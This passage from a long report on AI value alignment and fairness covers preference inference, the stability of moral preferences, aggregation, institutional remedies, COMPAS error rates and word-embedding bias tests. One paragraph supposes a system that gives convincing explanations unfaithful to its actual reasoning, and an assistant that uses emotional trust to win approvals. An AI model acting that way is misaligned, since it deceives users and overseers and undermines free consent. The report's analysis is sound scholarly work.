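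Suppose somebody takes the well-paid shift instead of helping the friend. On one account, R gives the shift 1 and helping 0, and the planner picks the action with the higher number. On another, R gives the shift −1 and helping 0, and the planner picks the lower number, so the person always does what he least wants. On a third, R gives everything 0, and the person takes shifts out of habit. All three predict the same behaviour. Watching for longer does not help, because one can build all three accounts for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

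Although the second account seems absurd, preferring the simplest explanation does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short extra step computes a person's behaviour from a full account of their wishes and planning, so no account can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The habit account is that description plus an instruction to ignore all wishes, so it is close to the shortest possible. The perverse account reverses two signs in the sensible one, so it is at most slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

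They prove this for programming languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is much longer than the habit account, because it would have to include the size of each bias in each person. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so an account of someone's mistakes contains information about whoever wrote it.

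A system that makes no assumptions about how people plan may serve them very badly. Whatever it does for a person, some reward function compatible with that person's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Yet people routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. If a woman runs for a train and misses it, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which did not come from observation alone. They hope that a system given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data. Asking people what they want also helps, but an answer is itself behaviour, so it helps only if one assumes that people usually know what they want and answer sincerely.

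Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought, but this conflates two problems. What somebody wants is a fact about that person, and knowing it leaves open whether anyone should act on it. In her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) imagines a narcissist who always puts himself first. He might keep the same preferences even after someone corrected his logic and his factual errors. A system could learn those preferences perfectly and still learn nothing about how to treat other people.

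### Assuming a framework and estimating the rest

If learning needs assumptions, developers can state some and use data to fill in the details. For instance, they might assume that certain features of a patient affect who should get a kidney, and that the effects of these features add together. They would then use people's choices to estimate how much each feature counts.

Spizzirri objects that this only moves the problem. The assumption that one score can represent the value of every outcome is already a moral position, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected it. Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct weighting. Developers can postpone the weighting by keeping all the options that no other option beats on every value, but the system eventually has to act on one of them.

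Moving the problem into an assumption can still be useful. Once developers write the assumption down, critics can challenge it, and developers can use data to draw conclusions under it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly defend ordinary learning methods relative to a stated model. It then becomes an empirical question whether people's answers are steady enough to estimate anything from.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable moral preferences are by asking online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers analysed only participants who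 had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

In one of the controversial pairs in the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants, had waited five years, would be able to work 10 hours a week and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited seven years, would be able to work 30 hours a week and was overweight. Participants chose A 63.2% of the time.

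Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a participant made their more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50%. For the three controversial pairs in the second study, average stability ranged from 85.8% to 87.9%. At that rate, a participant who saw a pair 20 times would choose one patient about 17 times and the other about 3. For the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, stability was at least 99%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

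Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, since on all three controversial pairs participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (for example, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1). The number of features that differed between the patients didn't explain much either. The closeness of the patients' total scores, calculated from each participant's own weights, explained more. The researchers estimated a weight β for every feature, using a formula in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are the sum of β × (A's value − B's value) over all features. Participants' choices tended to be less stable when their weights gave the two patients similar totals.

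This makes the finding less damaging than it seems. Participants were consistent in clear cases but changed their answers when their own weights gave the patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also measured stability only for individuals, so the average of a large group might change little. But they found that models fitted to different sessions of the same person gave significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided. Many surveys used to train such systems ask each person only once, so they cannot detect this. Instability in close cases also matters to the patient who loses out, because the result could depend on the day of the survey.

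A system that chooses its questions well still needs assumptions. In active learning, a program chooses each question based on earlier answers so that it can ask fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well this works depends on what the designers assumed about people's moral preferences and how much the answers vary.

### Whose judgements count, and how

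Many proposals avoid choosing a moral theory by having the system follow the combined views of society. Seth Baum (2020) argues that there is no single combined view to follow. Designers first have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one (aggregation).

The designers' decisions can change the result even when people's opinions stay the same. In an invented example, the welfare office asks ten residents whether inspectors may visit homes unannounced, on a scale from −3 (completely unacceptable) to +3 (completely acceptable). Six residents who have never claimed benefits answer +1, and four who have claimed them answer −3. The visits are acceptable by majority vote, six to four, but unacceptable by the average, which is −0.6. If the office had asked a yes-or-no question, it could not have calculated this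 average. If it had asked only people who had never claimed benefits, it would have found unanimous approval.

The office could ask residents which method they prefer, but it would then need a method for combining their answers. Democracies have the same difficulty, yet most people still see value in elections and defend a procedure with reasons, for example that everyone affected should have an equal vote. Designers can defend their choice of procedure in the same way, and in some cases the choice hardly matters because every reasonable procedure gives the same result. In the second study, more than 99% of the answers to the three easy kidney pairs favoured the same patient. The designers' decisions matter most in contested cases, where people are also most likely to want data to settle the question.

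Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that combining people's opinions does not remove the need to weigh moral considerations against one another. They discuss a system that must decide whether to remove the photograph "Napalm Girl" from a social media site. The picture shows a naked child who is still alive, and it is also a historic record of the horrors of war. If historical value comes first, the system must leave the picture up. If the system instead gives 3 points to removing the picture and 4 to leaving it, and permits any option with a positive score, it may do either. A public vote could settle what happens to this picture, but it would not show which consideration decided the matter, and the system needs that information for the next picture. Baum and Slavkovik object that a model trained on people's preferences contains some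 such weighing, but in a form that nobody can easily inspect.

Even a good procedure can start from corrupted opinions. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warns that anyone who can shift society's values beforehand can bias the system that later learns them. Propaganda affects elections in the same way, so this risk is a reason to protect the data but isn't enough reason to reject the method.

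### Hard choices

Chang argues that developers misunderstand what values are like. They give a machine a proxy for the value they care about and assume the proxy will work in a wide range of circumstances. King Midas made this mistake when he asked for gold but wanted health, friendship and his daughter's love. Amazon made it with a recruitment program that looked for the best applicants by comparing them with past hires. Chang wants systems to process information about values themselves, with separate small algorithms for kinds of choice in which the same things matter.

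It is unclear where such information would come from. If people supply it by evaluating cases, it is again a record of human judgements, though perhaps a more careful one than a list of past hires.

Chang's point about hard choices is more distinctive. In earlier philosophical work, Chang argued that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose two patients seem to have equally strong claims to a kidney. If their claims were exactly equal, one more week of expected life for either patient would tip the balance. If it doesn't, the claims were not exactly equal, although neither was stronger. A survey that makes participants pick a patient records a preference in such a case, just as it does in an easy one.

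In the draft, Chang proposes that systems hand genuinely hard choices to people. Chang thinks people's responses to these choices are part of how human values develop, not just reports of preferences they already had. On this view, earlier data could not have contained the answer, because nobody had settled it yet.

A critic might answer that a person who wavers over two patients may be unsure which has the better claim. The kidney experiments fit both interpretations, since people would waver over close cases whether the patients were on a par or only hard to compare. Data could still be useful under Chang's proposal, because slow answers, changes of mind and disagreement help to identify the cases that a system should pass on, even if they do not show why those cases are hard.

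### Values that change after the data are gathered

The arguments so far would apply even if values never changed. Spizzirri adds that widespread use of AI systems can change what a value means, so a system trained on a record of that value can make the record out of date.

Transparency is one example. Developers who train a system to be transparent may mean that it should explain its answers clearly. If the system later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, people need to distinguish a clear explanation from a faithful one, and the old training examples do not mark the difference. Consent is another example. At first it means that the user has explicitly approved an action. Once an assistant can build a user's emotional trust, the user may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and explicit approval no longer guarantees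 a free choice.

Spizzirri accepts that continuing to collect data and retrain is the right direction, but objects that each round of training produces another fixed target, which the system pursues until the next round. Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values develop continuously through its dealings with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. *The Specification Trap* is the first of six planned papers and mainly diagnoses the problem.

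The examples do not show that retraining must fail. Spizzirri can explain the difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one in a few sentences, so developers can explain it to the people who label their data, or write it into a model's principles. Laws also fall behind events, and legislators amend them. The argument does show that someone has to notice the new distinction first. Until then, a system may score well on every test its developers have while failing by the standard they would choose if they had noticed it.

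### Supplying a premise and judging well

Hume's argument, the learning theorems and the results about preferences all support the claim that somebody has to supply a premise about what matters. They do not show that a system trained on data cannot judge well. Human judges do not derive the authority of the law from the case files either, and some of them are excellent. Suppose the welfare office's managers decide to investigate only when the chance of finding a serious error is high enough to justify the intrusion. A model may apply this standard better or worse than the staff do, and one would have to compare their decisions to find out.

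The claim about premises counts against a common defence of such systems, that they are neutral because their values came from the data. If an applicant asks why the office searched her bank statements, error rates for similar applications are only part of the answer. The managers who set the standard should also give her their reason for it.

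## The case for means outside the technology

An applicant who hears the managers' reason for searching her bank statements may think the reason is bad, or that it is good but does not fit her case. Either way, she needs someone who will listen and can change the decision, which a more accurate model does not provide. Supporters of the third view argue that institutions are needed however good the model becomes. They often combine three arguments: institutions can find facts missing from the data, have authority that a prediction lacks, and change the conditions that the data record. These arguments face different objections, so it helps to separate them.

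### What each means contributes

Law sets limits that an organisation must respect even when breaking them would improve its predictions. A legislature could, for example, forbid the welfare office to use applicants' nationality to predict errors. Appeals bring out facts about a case, such as the fact that money that looked like hidden income was the sister's contribution to a funeral. Public deliberation settles priorities. Residents, including benefit claimants, could discuss whether finding eight more errors is worth 92 more fruitless investigations.

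Professionals can handle exceptions. They can examine a case in person, depart from the rule and answer for doing so. A nurse who met the amputee in the caregiver example would see at once that "no foot problems" was misleading. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that people can deal with grey areas and ambiguity in a way that mathematically defined processes cannot. This is a weaker reason for keeping professionals, because a chatbot can discuss an ambiguous case at length. Finally, reform changes the conditions behind the data. If many errors come from a confusing form, the office can rewrite it and have fewer errors to predict.

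Companies have often offered ethical principles where critics wanted law. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) calls such principles "toothless" because nothing happens to those who ignore them. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Ben Green (2021) cites a count of 84 sets of AI guidelines with much the same broad principles, and notes that company ethics boards lacked the power to veto projects. He also recounts that when the European Commission asked an expert group for guidelines, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that no application should cross, but industry representatives had them removed.

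Green proposes a sociotechnical account of technology ethics, which means studying ethical principles together with the people and institutions that use them. Scholars of technology already reject the ideas that machines are neutral, that they determine social outcomes by themselves and that they can solve every social problem. Green thinks people make the same mistakes about ethics. A company's principles reflect whoever wrote them, and their effect depends on the company's incentives, its engineers, political pressure and regulation. He therefore wants principles to be part of a wider effort that includes activism, policy reform and new engineering practices.

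The same reasoning applies to law, since companies lobby over statutes too. In their editorial for the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Green and Kathy Pham report Salomé Viljoen's argument that people fight over law much as they fight over ethics, and that law helped create the crises in technology. Law does have the advantage that somebody outside the company can enforce it, but this is a narrower advantage than its supporters sometimes suggest.

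### The job advertisement

In *Ethical AI is Not about AI* (*Communications of the ACM*, February 2023), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use job advertising to test the idea of a purely technical solution to unfairness. Suppose a social network shows an advertisement for engineering jobs to 10,000 women and 10,000 men. The program has achieved equality in the category its designers chose, but the 20,000 people might include hardly anyone over 50. The wording might put some readers off, and qualified people without internet access never see the advertisement. An employer can still reject every woman who applies. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that fairness also needs "non-computational strategies", including changes in organisations, governance and society.

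An unequal result can arise without prejudiced code. In 2019 Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advertisement for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that was meant to be gender-neutral. The network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, considering both the advertisers' bids and how likely the user was to click. Fewer women than men saw the job advertisement. Companies selling products compete hard for younger women's attention, so it cost more to reach them.

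Better code could correct this imbalance, for instance by auctioning women's and men's ad views separately until the numbers match. But the extra views by women cost more, and either the employer or the network has to pay for them. If neither volunteers, a law might have to require one of them to pay. Correcting the imbalance therefore takes both a technical method and a non-technical decision about who pays.

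Johnson and Verdicchio also argue, more abstractly, that nobody can add ethics to software because the two are different kinds of thing. Software consists of computations, while ethical concepts get their meaning from people, who keep reinterpreting them. In medicine, for example, respect for persons came to require informed consent only in the 1970s. Design can still serve a value, as when a speed limiter in a lorry makes a road safer without containing any concept of safety. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that ethical problems often have parts that a computer can solve. Their argument is more convincing as a reason for people to keep checking whether the computed part, such as equal numbers of views, still serves the value they had in mind.

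On a relational account of values, people attribute values to a system because of its effects and their own relation to it, so the values are never simply in the code. For example, many Israelis associate Iron Dome, Israel's missile interception system, with protecting lives, while others see it as an instrument of domination. If militants find a way to get more missiles through, the system protects fewer people even though its code has not changed.

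The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes such cases differently, distinguishing the values designers embed in a system from those it realises in use. In practice, both descriptions lead to similar advice about watching what a system does after its release and consulting people beyond its designers. The relational account needs care because people can fail to notice an injustice. Women who never see the job advertisement lose a chance even if nobody has called the network unfair.

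### The argument from knowledge

Some relevant facts come out only when affected people speak. The applicant had no reason to mention the funeral on her form, because she did not know that a deposit would look suspicious. She can explain it only after the office tells her what it found, so a longer form would be a poor substitute for an appeal. Being heard may also affect whether she accepts the result. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that machine-learning decisions often rely on general trends, and that people are less likely to see a decision as legitimate when they feel nobody considered their situation.

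Groups can have such knowledge too. Seasonal workers might know that their payslips regularly arrive after the office's deadline, which makes honest estimates of income look like false declarations. But the office will learn this only if the workers have a real chance to say so. Carnegie Council's *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* warns that the people most vulnerable to harm from AI systems are often the least able to join the conversation, because they lack digital access or skills. Organisers may also include them in a discussion but give them no part in the decision.

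A developer can reply that missing knowledge is a reason to collect better data. The office could add a column for the source of each deposit, or have a chatbot question applicants before anyone opens an investigation. Someone has to complain about the first case involving a funeral before the office knows which column to add, but by the hundredth such case the model may have the information it needs. The argument therefore strongly supports listening to people, but gives weaker support to any particular institution for doing so. How much of the missing knowledge better data can supply depends on which facts people can record in advance.

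### The argument from authority

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) raises the possibility that, if a system modelled people's beliefs accurately, AI agents could in theory vote on behalf of stakeholders, with an "election" for every decision. The argument from authority is that even if a model could predict without error what every resident would decide, it would not be entitled to decide for them.

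In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should rule because they know best what should be done. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" The same objection applies to prediction. A man may know exactly which flat his sister would choose, but he cannot sign the lease in her name unless she has authorised him.

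For voting, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives more specific reasons. Voters determine for themselves how their preferences count. An AI system instead infers preferences from language and weights them in ways that are hard to interpret, so citizens could not verify that it had treated everyone's input equally. Better tools for inspecting models might solve that problem, but they would not answer a further objection, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that citizens of a democracy should share equally in controlling the state. A resident whose AI agent votes correctly while she is asleep has exercised no control and has had no chance to hear her neighbours and change her mind.

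In *Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes whether a decision is well justified from whether a body with proper authority made it through a legitimate procedure. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately. This requires explanations that ordinary citizens can follow, though not necessarily a technical account of how a model works. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees, so an opaque system can make an institution less legitimate without making it wholly illegitimate.

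The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund's question in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) adds that majorities boss people around too, for example when they impose a tariff on consumers. Estlund argues in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that expertise justifies authority only if reasonable citizens generally could accept the claim to expertise. Some could reasonably doubt that economists know best. Caplan thinks this argument comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

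Caplan makes a fair point against unlimited majority rule, and it supports laws that protect minorities. But it does little to justify rule by a system that predicts votes. Predicting what the majority would choose is different from determining what is best, so the system's operator cannot claim a right to rule on the grounds that the system identifies the best choice.

Unconscious patients are a harder case because they cannot make decisions. Under the standard of substituted judgement, a relative or other surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a normative claim that doctors should act on the answer. Some ethicists want to help answer the question with a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a program that would estimate the patient's wishes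 from information about that individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes one view on which respecting autonomy is just a matter of getting the right answer, and another on which the means of reaching it also matter.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* discusses the second view and reports the objection that a statistical estimate differs in kind from a preference that the patient formed, thought over and authorised for later use. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Brian Earp and his co-authors accept that accuracy alone is not enough, but answer that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour. This makes the estimate more personal, but it is still not a decision made by the patient.

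The objection also applies to human surrogates. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* points out that if autonomy means making one's own decision, a relative's guess does no more for it than a program's. A relative may still have authority because the patient or the law appointed them. A patient could likewise authorise a P4 in advance, and the doctors could then rely on the patient's consent as well as the program's accuracy.

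The argument from authority is weaker in the case of the welfare office. If the law already lets the office choose which applications to investigate, staff who consult a model are not taking that choice from anyone. The argument is strongest when a prediction replaces a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a voter or a conscious patient.

### The argument from causes

Even a model that has every relevant fact and serves a legitimate court can pass on an injustice that began elsewhere. Green (2021) develops this argument in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, using the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants.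 The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races.

Both statements can be true. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 40 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people a program labels high-risk reoffend, and 10% of the others do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
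| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High risk and reoffend | 36 | 12 |
| High risk but do not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| All who do not reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| **Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled** | **40%** | **10%** |

The label means the same in both groups, which researchers call sufficiency, but harmless members of group A are four times as likely to receive it. Equal error rates, which researchers call separation, would require labeling people differently. Except in rare cases, no program can satisfy both definitions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

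Green then considers a program that makes no mistakes. It would label 40 people in group A and 20 in group B as high-risk, and it would satisfy both definitions. If judges detained everyone with that label, they would still jail twice as many people from group A as from group B. Green argues that past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, so a perfect program would in effect punish them for those conditions while appearing fair.

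He proposes changes both before and after the prediction. Governments can first reduce the difference in risk through education, welfare and affordable housing. They can then make a high-risk label less harmful, for example by responding with support instead of detention. The same reasoning applies to university admissions, where a fairer selection program does not make schools more equal. Governments could improve the schools and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

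Green would still use algorithms to direct support to people or to help clear old criminal records. He also accepts standard fairness methods where the differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the consequences of the decision do not worsen one. His argument is partly about how predictions are used, because a score used to jail more people from group A could be used, with the same accuracy, to give more of them housing or treatment.

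The argument shows that a fair model can leave an unfair society as it was, but not that the model's errors are unimportant. Green concedes that a perfect program might help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge would otherwise stereotype as dangerous. Broader reforms, such as better schools, would come too late to help defendants who already face a hearing.

### What speaks for technical repair

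Advocates of algorithms raise a serious objection, that the human institutions are often the problem. Many American courts adopted risk scores because of concern about prejudiced judges. Appeals take time and cost money, and the people with the best cases may be too ill or frightened to bring them. A public meeting may attract mostly residents who have free evenings and strong opinions. These problems do not refute the argument from authority, since a slow court can still be the right body to decide, but they weaken the arguments from knowledge and causes, which depend on institutions actually finding the facts or changing the conditions. Studies of oversight, appeal and participation are needed to show how often institutions do so.

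Technical repairs also have advantages. The welfare office can run last year's 1,000 applications through a revised model and see exactly whose result changes, whereas its staff cannot judge the same files again as if they had never seen them. A correction to the model applies to every later applicant, while a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. Green quotes Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that algorithms make people state their principles more explicitly and "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs". He objects that this clarity covers only the options in the model. If those are release and detention, the results will not include support. But someone who wants to add support can use the same figures to argue for it.

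The claim that "society must change" can also become an excuse. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) discusses a program that sharpened blurred photographs and gave Barack Obama a white face. The AI researcher Yann LeCun explained that such systems are biased when their data are biased. Zajko warns that developers can use such claims to place the source of the problem outside their own work and responsibility. He concludes that developers should take social inequality into account, since reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. But his warning also applies to critics who treat every repair as superficial. The social network can correct who sees its job advertisement now, even if some employers will still turn women away at the interview.

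## What word statistics carry besides meaning

LeCun's explanation, that systems are biased when their data are biased, is fairly easy to check for photographs, because a developer can count the faces in a training set. Text is harder to check, because a prejudice can run through billions of ordinary sentences even if hardly any of them state it. The computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found a way to look for it by adapting a psychological test to work on words instead of people. Their article *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in April 2017, reported that a standard program trained on web pages had picked up many of the associations that psychologists find in people. The program associated flowers with pleasant things, men with careers, and African American names with unpleasant things.

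### Words as lists of numbers

The researchers tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A program computes the vector from the words that occur near that word. This works because words with similar meanings tend to have similar surroundings. *FAQ for our semantics paper* (Bryson, 2017) gives the example of "I need to go home and feed my", which can continue with "cat" or "dog" but not with "justice". A program can therefore find that cats and dogs are alike even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

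Caliskan and colleagues mainly used GloVe, an embedding that its developers had computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. GloVe is based on counts of how often each word occurs within a ten-word window of each other word. The text contains 2.2 million different tokens, so a full table of counts would need 2.2 million columns for every word, and most of the entries would be zero. GloVe instead represents each word with only 300 numbers, which are adjusted to fit the pattern of the counts as closely as possible. Words that occur near the same words end up with similar numbers. Reducing the counts to so few numbers also brings out faint patterns, and raw counts had given much weaker results in earlier pilot work.

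Narayanan announced the draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. One reader suspected that the method was circular, because whoever arranged the words by meaning would have built in their own prejudices. But GloVe doesn't use a list of meanings, and the researchers used vectors that other people had already computed, which left them less room to steer the result.

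To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

Suppose word vectors had two numbers instead of 300, with the invented values (3, 4) for "cat", (4, 3) for "dog" and (4, −3) for "justice". Each vector has a length of 5. The cosine of "cat" and "dog" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the cosine of "cat" and "justice" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means they point in broadly opposite directions.

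### An association test for people

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. It measures associations through response times rather than stated opinions. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys as quickly as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insets and unpleasant words share the other. In another, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of the association.

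Greenwald's team expressed this difference as an effect size, which is the difference between the average times (after taking logarithms) divided by their standard deviation, which measures their spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.35, with 32 participants. The team chose this comparison because a preference for flowers raises no social concern. They then used the same procedure with first names. The 26 participants paired European American names with pleasant words more easily than African American names, with an effect size of 1.17.

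### The same test for words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces response times with cosines. It needs four lists of words. Two contain the target words, for example flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two contain the attribute words, for example pleasant (A) and unpleasant (B). Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

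Suppose "rose" has an average cosine of 0.45 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, so its score is 0.30. Let "daisy" score 0.20, "ant" −0.10 and "moth" −0.20. (These figures are invented.) The effect size measures how far apart the flowers and the insects are:

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The average of all four scores is 0.05, and the scores differ from it by 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.25. The squares of these differences average 0.0425, so the population standard deviation is √0.0425, or about 0.206. The effect size is 0.40/0.206, or about 1.9. It cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation of all the scores is at least half the difference between the two averages.

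A permutation test then checks whether the result could be luck. Its statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, here 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80. The program splits the pooled target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often a split gives a larger statistic than the real one. (The article's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, as here.) Four words allow six splits, and only the real one reaches 0.80. A random split would match it a sixth of the time, so a test with four words is weak evidence. The published test used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow more than 100 trillion splits, and fewer than one in ten million gave a larger statistic.

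The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate relative to the spread of their scores, so a large one doesn't mean the association is strong in absolute terms. If all four scores in the example were a hundredth as large, the effect size would still be about 1.9. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing their figures directly with the IAT's, because the WEAT's "subjects" are words.

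### What the researchers found

Caliskan and colleagues repeated eight IATs for which suitable word lists were available. They then reran the tests on vectors that the developers of another program, word2vec, had trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. In the table, a positive figure means the group named first is more closely associated with the attribute named first.

| Target words | Attribute words | IAT, people | WEAT, web text (GloVe) | WEAT, news (word2vec) |
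|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | male / female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | male / female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
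| Mental / physical illness | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All eight associations went in the same direction in the web text as in people. The link between gender and careers had the smallest effect of the eight in people but the largest in the web text, which is a good reason not to treat the two sets of effect sizes as measurements on one scale.

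The results were less uniform in the news text, where the effect for race fell from 1.41 to 0.58 and the effect for age disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues note that the news collection is much smaller and that many of the names are rare in it, which makes the names' vectors less reliable. That is plausible, but journalists may also write about people differently from other people writing on the web, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

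Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers, varying only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the web text, these names were also more closely associated with pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Caliskan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that implicit bias helps explain the employers' decisions. The support is indirect because the text came from the web at large and nobody tested the employers.

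### Jobs and first names

Some of the associations in the text match facts about the world. To measure this, the researchers developed a related test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It scores a word by how much closer it is to female words than to male words, divided by the standard deviation of its cosine similarities with all of them. For 50 occupations, the correlation between this score and the percentage of women in each, taken from American labour statistics for 2015, was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation between the score and the percentage of people with that name who are women was 0.84. This match may be weaker because the most recent figures they found for names came from the 1990 census.

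Narayanan wrote in the announcement that the percentage of women in an occupation can be predicted solely from how close the occupation's name is to feminine words. This goes slightly too far, because somebody needs the real percentages to convert the closeness scores into percentages. A high correlation can also hide exaggeration. If people wrote about a job with 40% women as though it had 20%, and a job with 60% as though it had 80%, the scores could still correlate perfectly with the real percentages.

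In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, Bryson (2017) stresses that the representations that produce the gender stereotypes are also highly correlated with real facts, but rejects the conclusion that the prejudices are therefore true. Labour statistics can show what share of nurses are women, but there are no comparable statistics on how pleasant people named Jamal are.

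### Telling a prejudice from other associations

A program that has only the vectors cannot tell which associations are harmless, which are accurate and which are prejudiced. Flowers are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects are (effect size 1.50), and European American names are more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names are (effect size 1.41). Only the association with names wrongs anyone, but that difference can't be found in the vectors or in the effect sizes, which were calculated with the same formula. A reader of the table sees it immediately because they know that names belong to people and have some idea of how white Americans have treated Black Americans.

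Machine learning researchers use "bias" for any prior information that guides a system's conclusions, while in everyday speech the word implies unfairness. This report uses "bias" for any regularity a system has learned and "prejudice" for a bias that people judge harmful or unjust. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) separates three things that people call bias. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that every learning method needs. Sampling bias comes from unrepresentative data, such as a language model trained only on Victorian novels. Systemic bias comes from society and may persist even when developers have dealt with the other two. Even a perfectly representative sample of the web would contain the prejudices people express there.

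Checking which associations are false would not identify every prejudice, because accurate associations can also do harm. According to the University of Bath's announcement of the study, 77% of computer programmers in the United States are male. A translation program that turned every programmer of unstated sex into "he" would be wrong about every woman, even though it would be right about most programmers. Google Translate did something similar at the time with the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she". It translated "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse".

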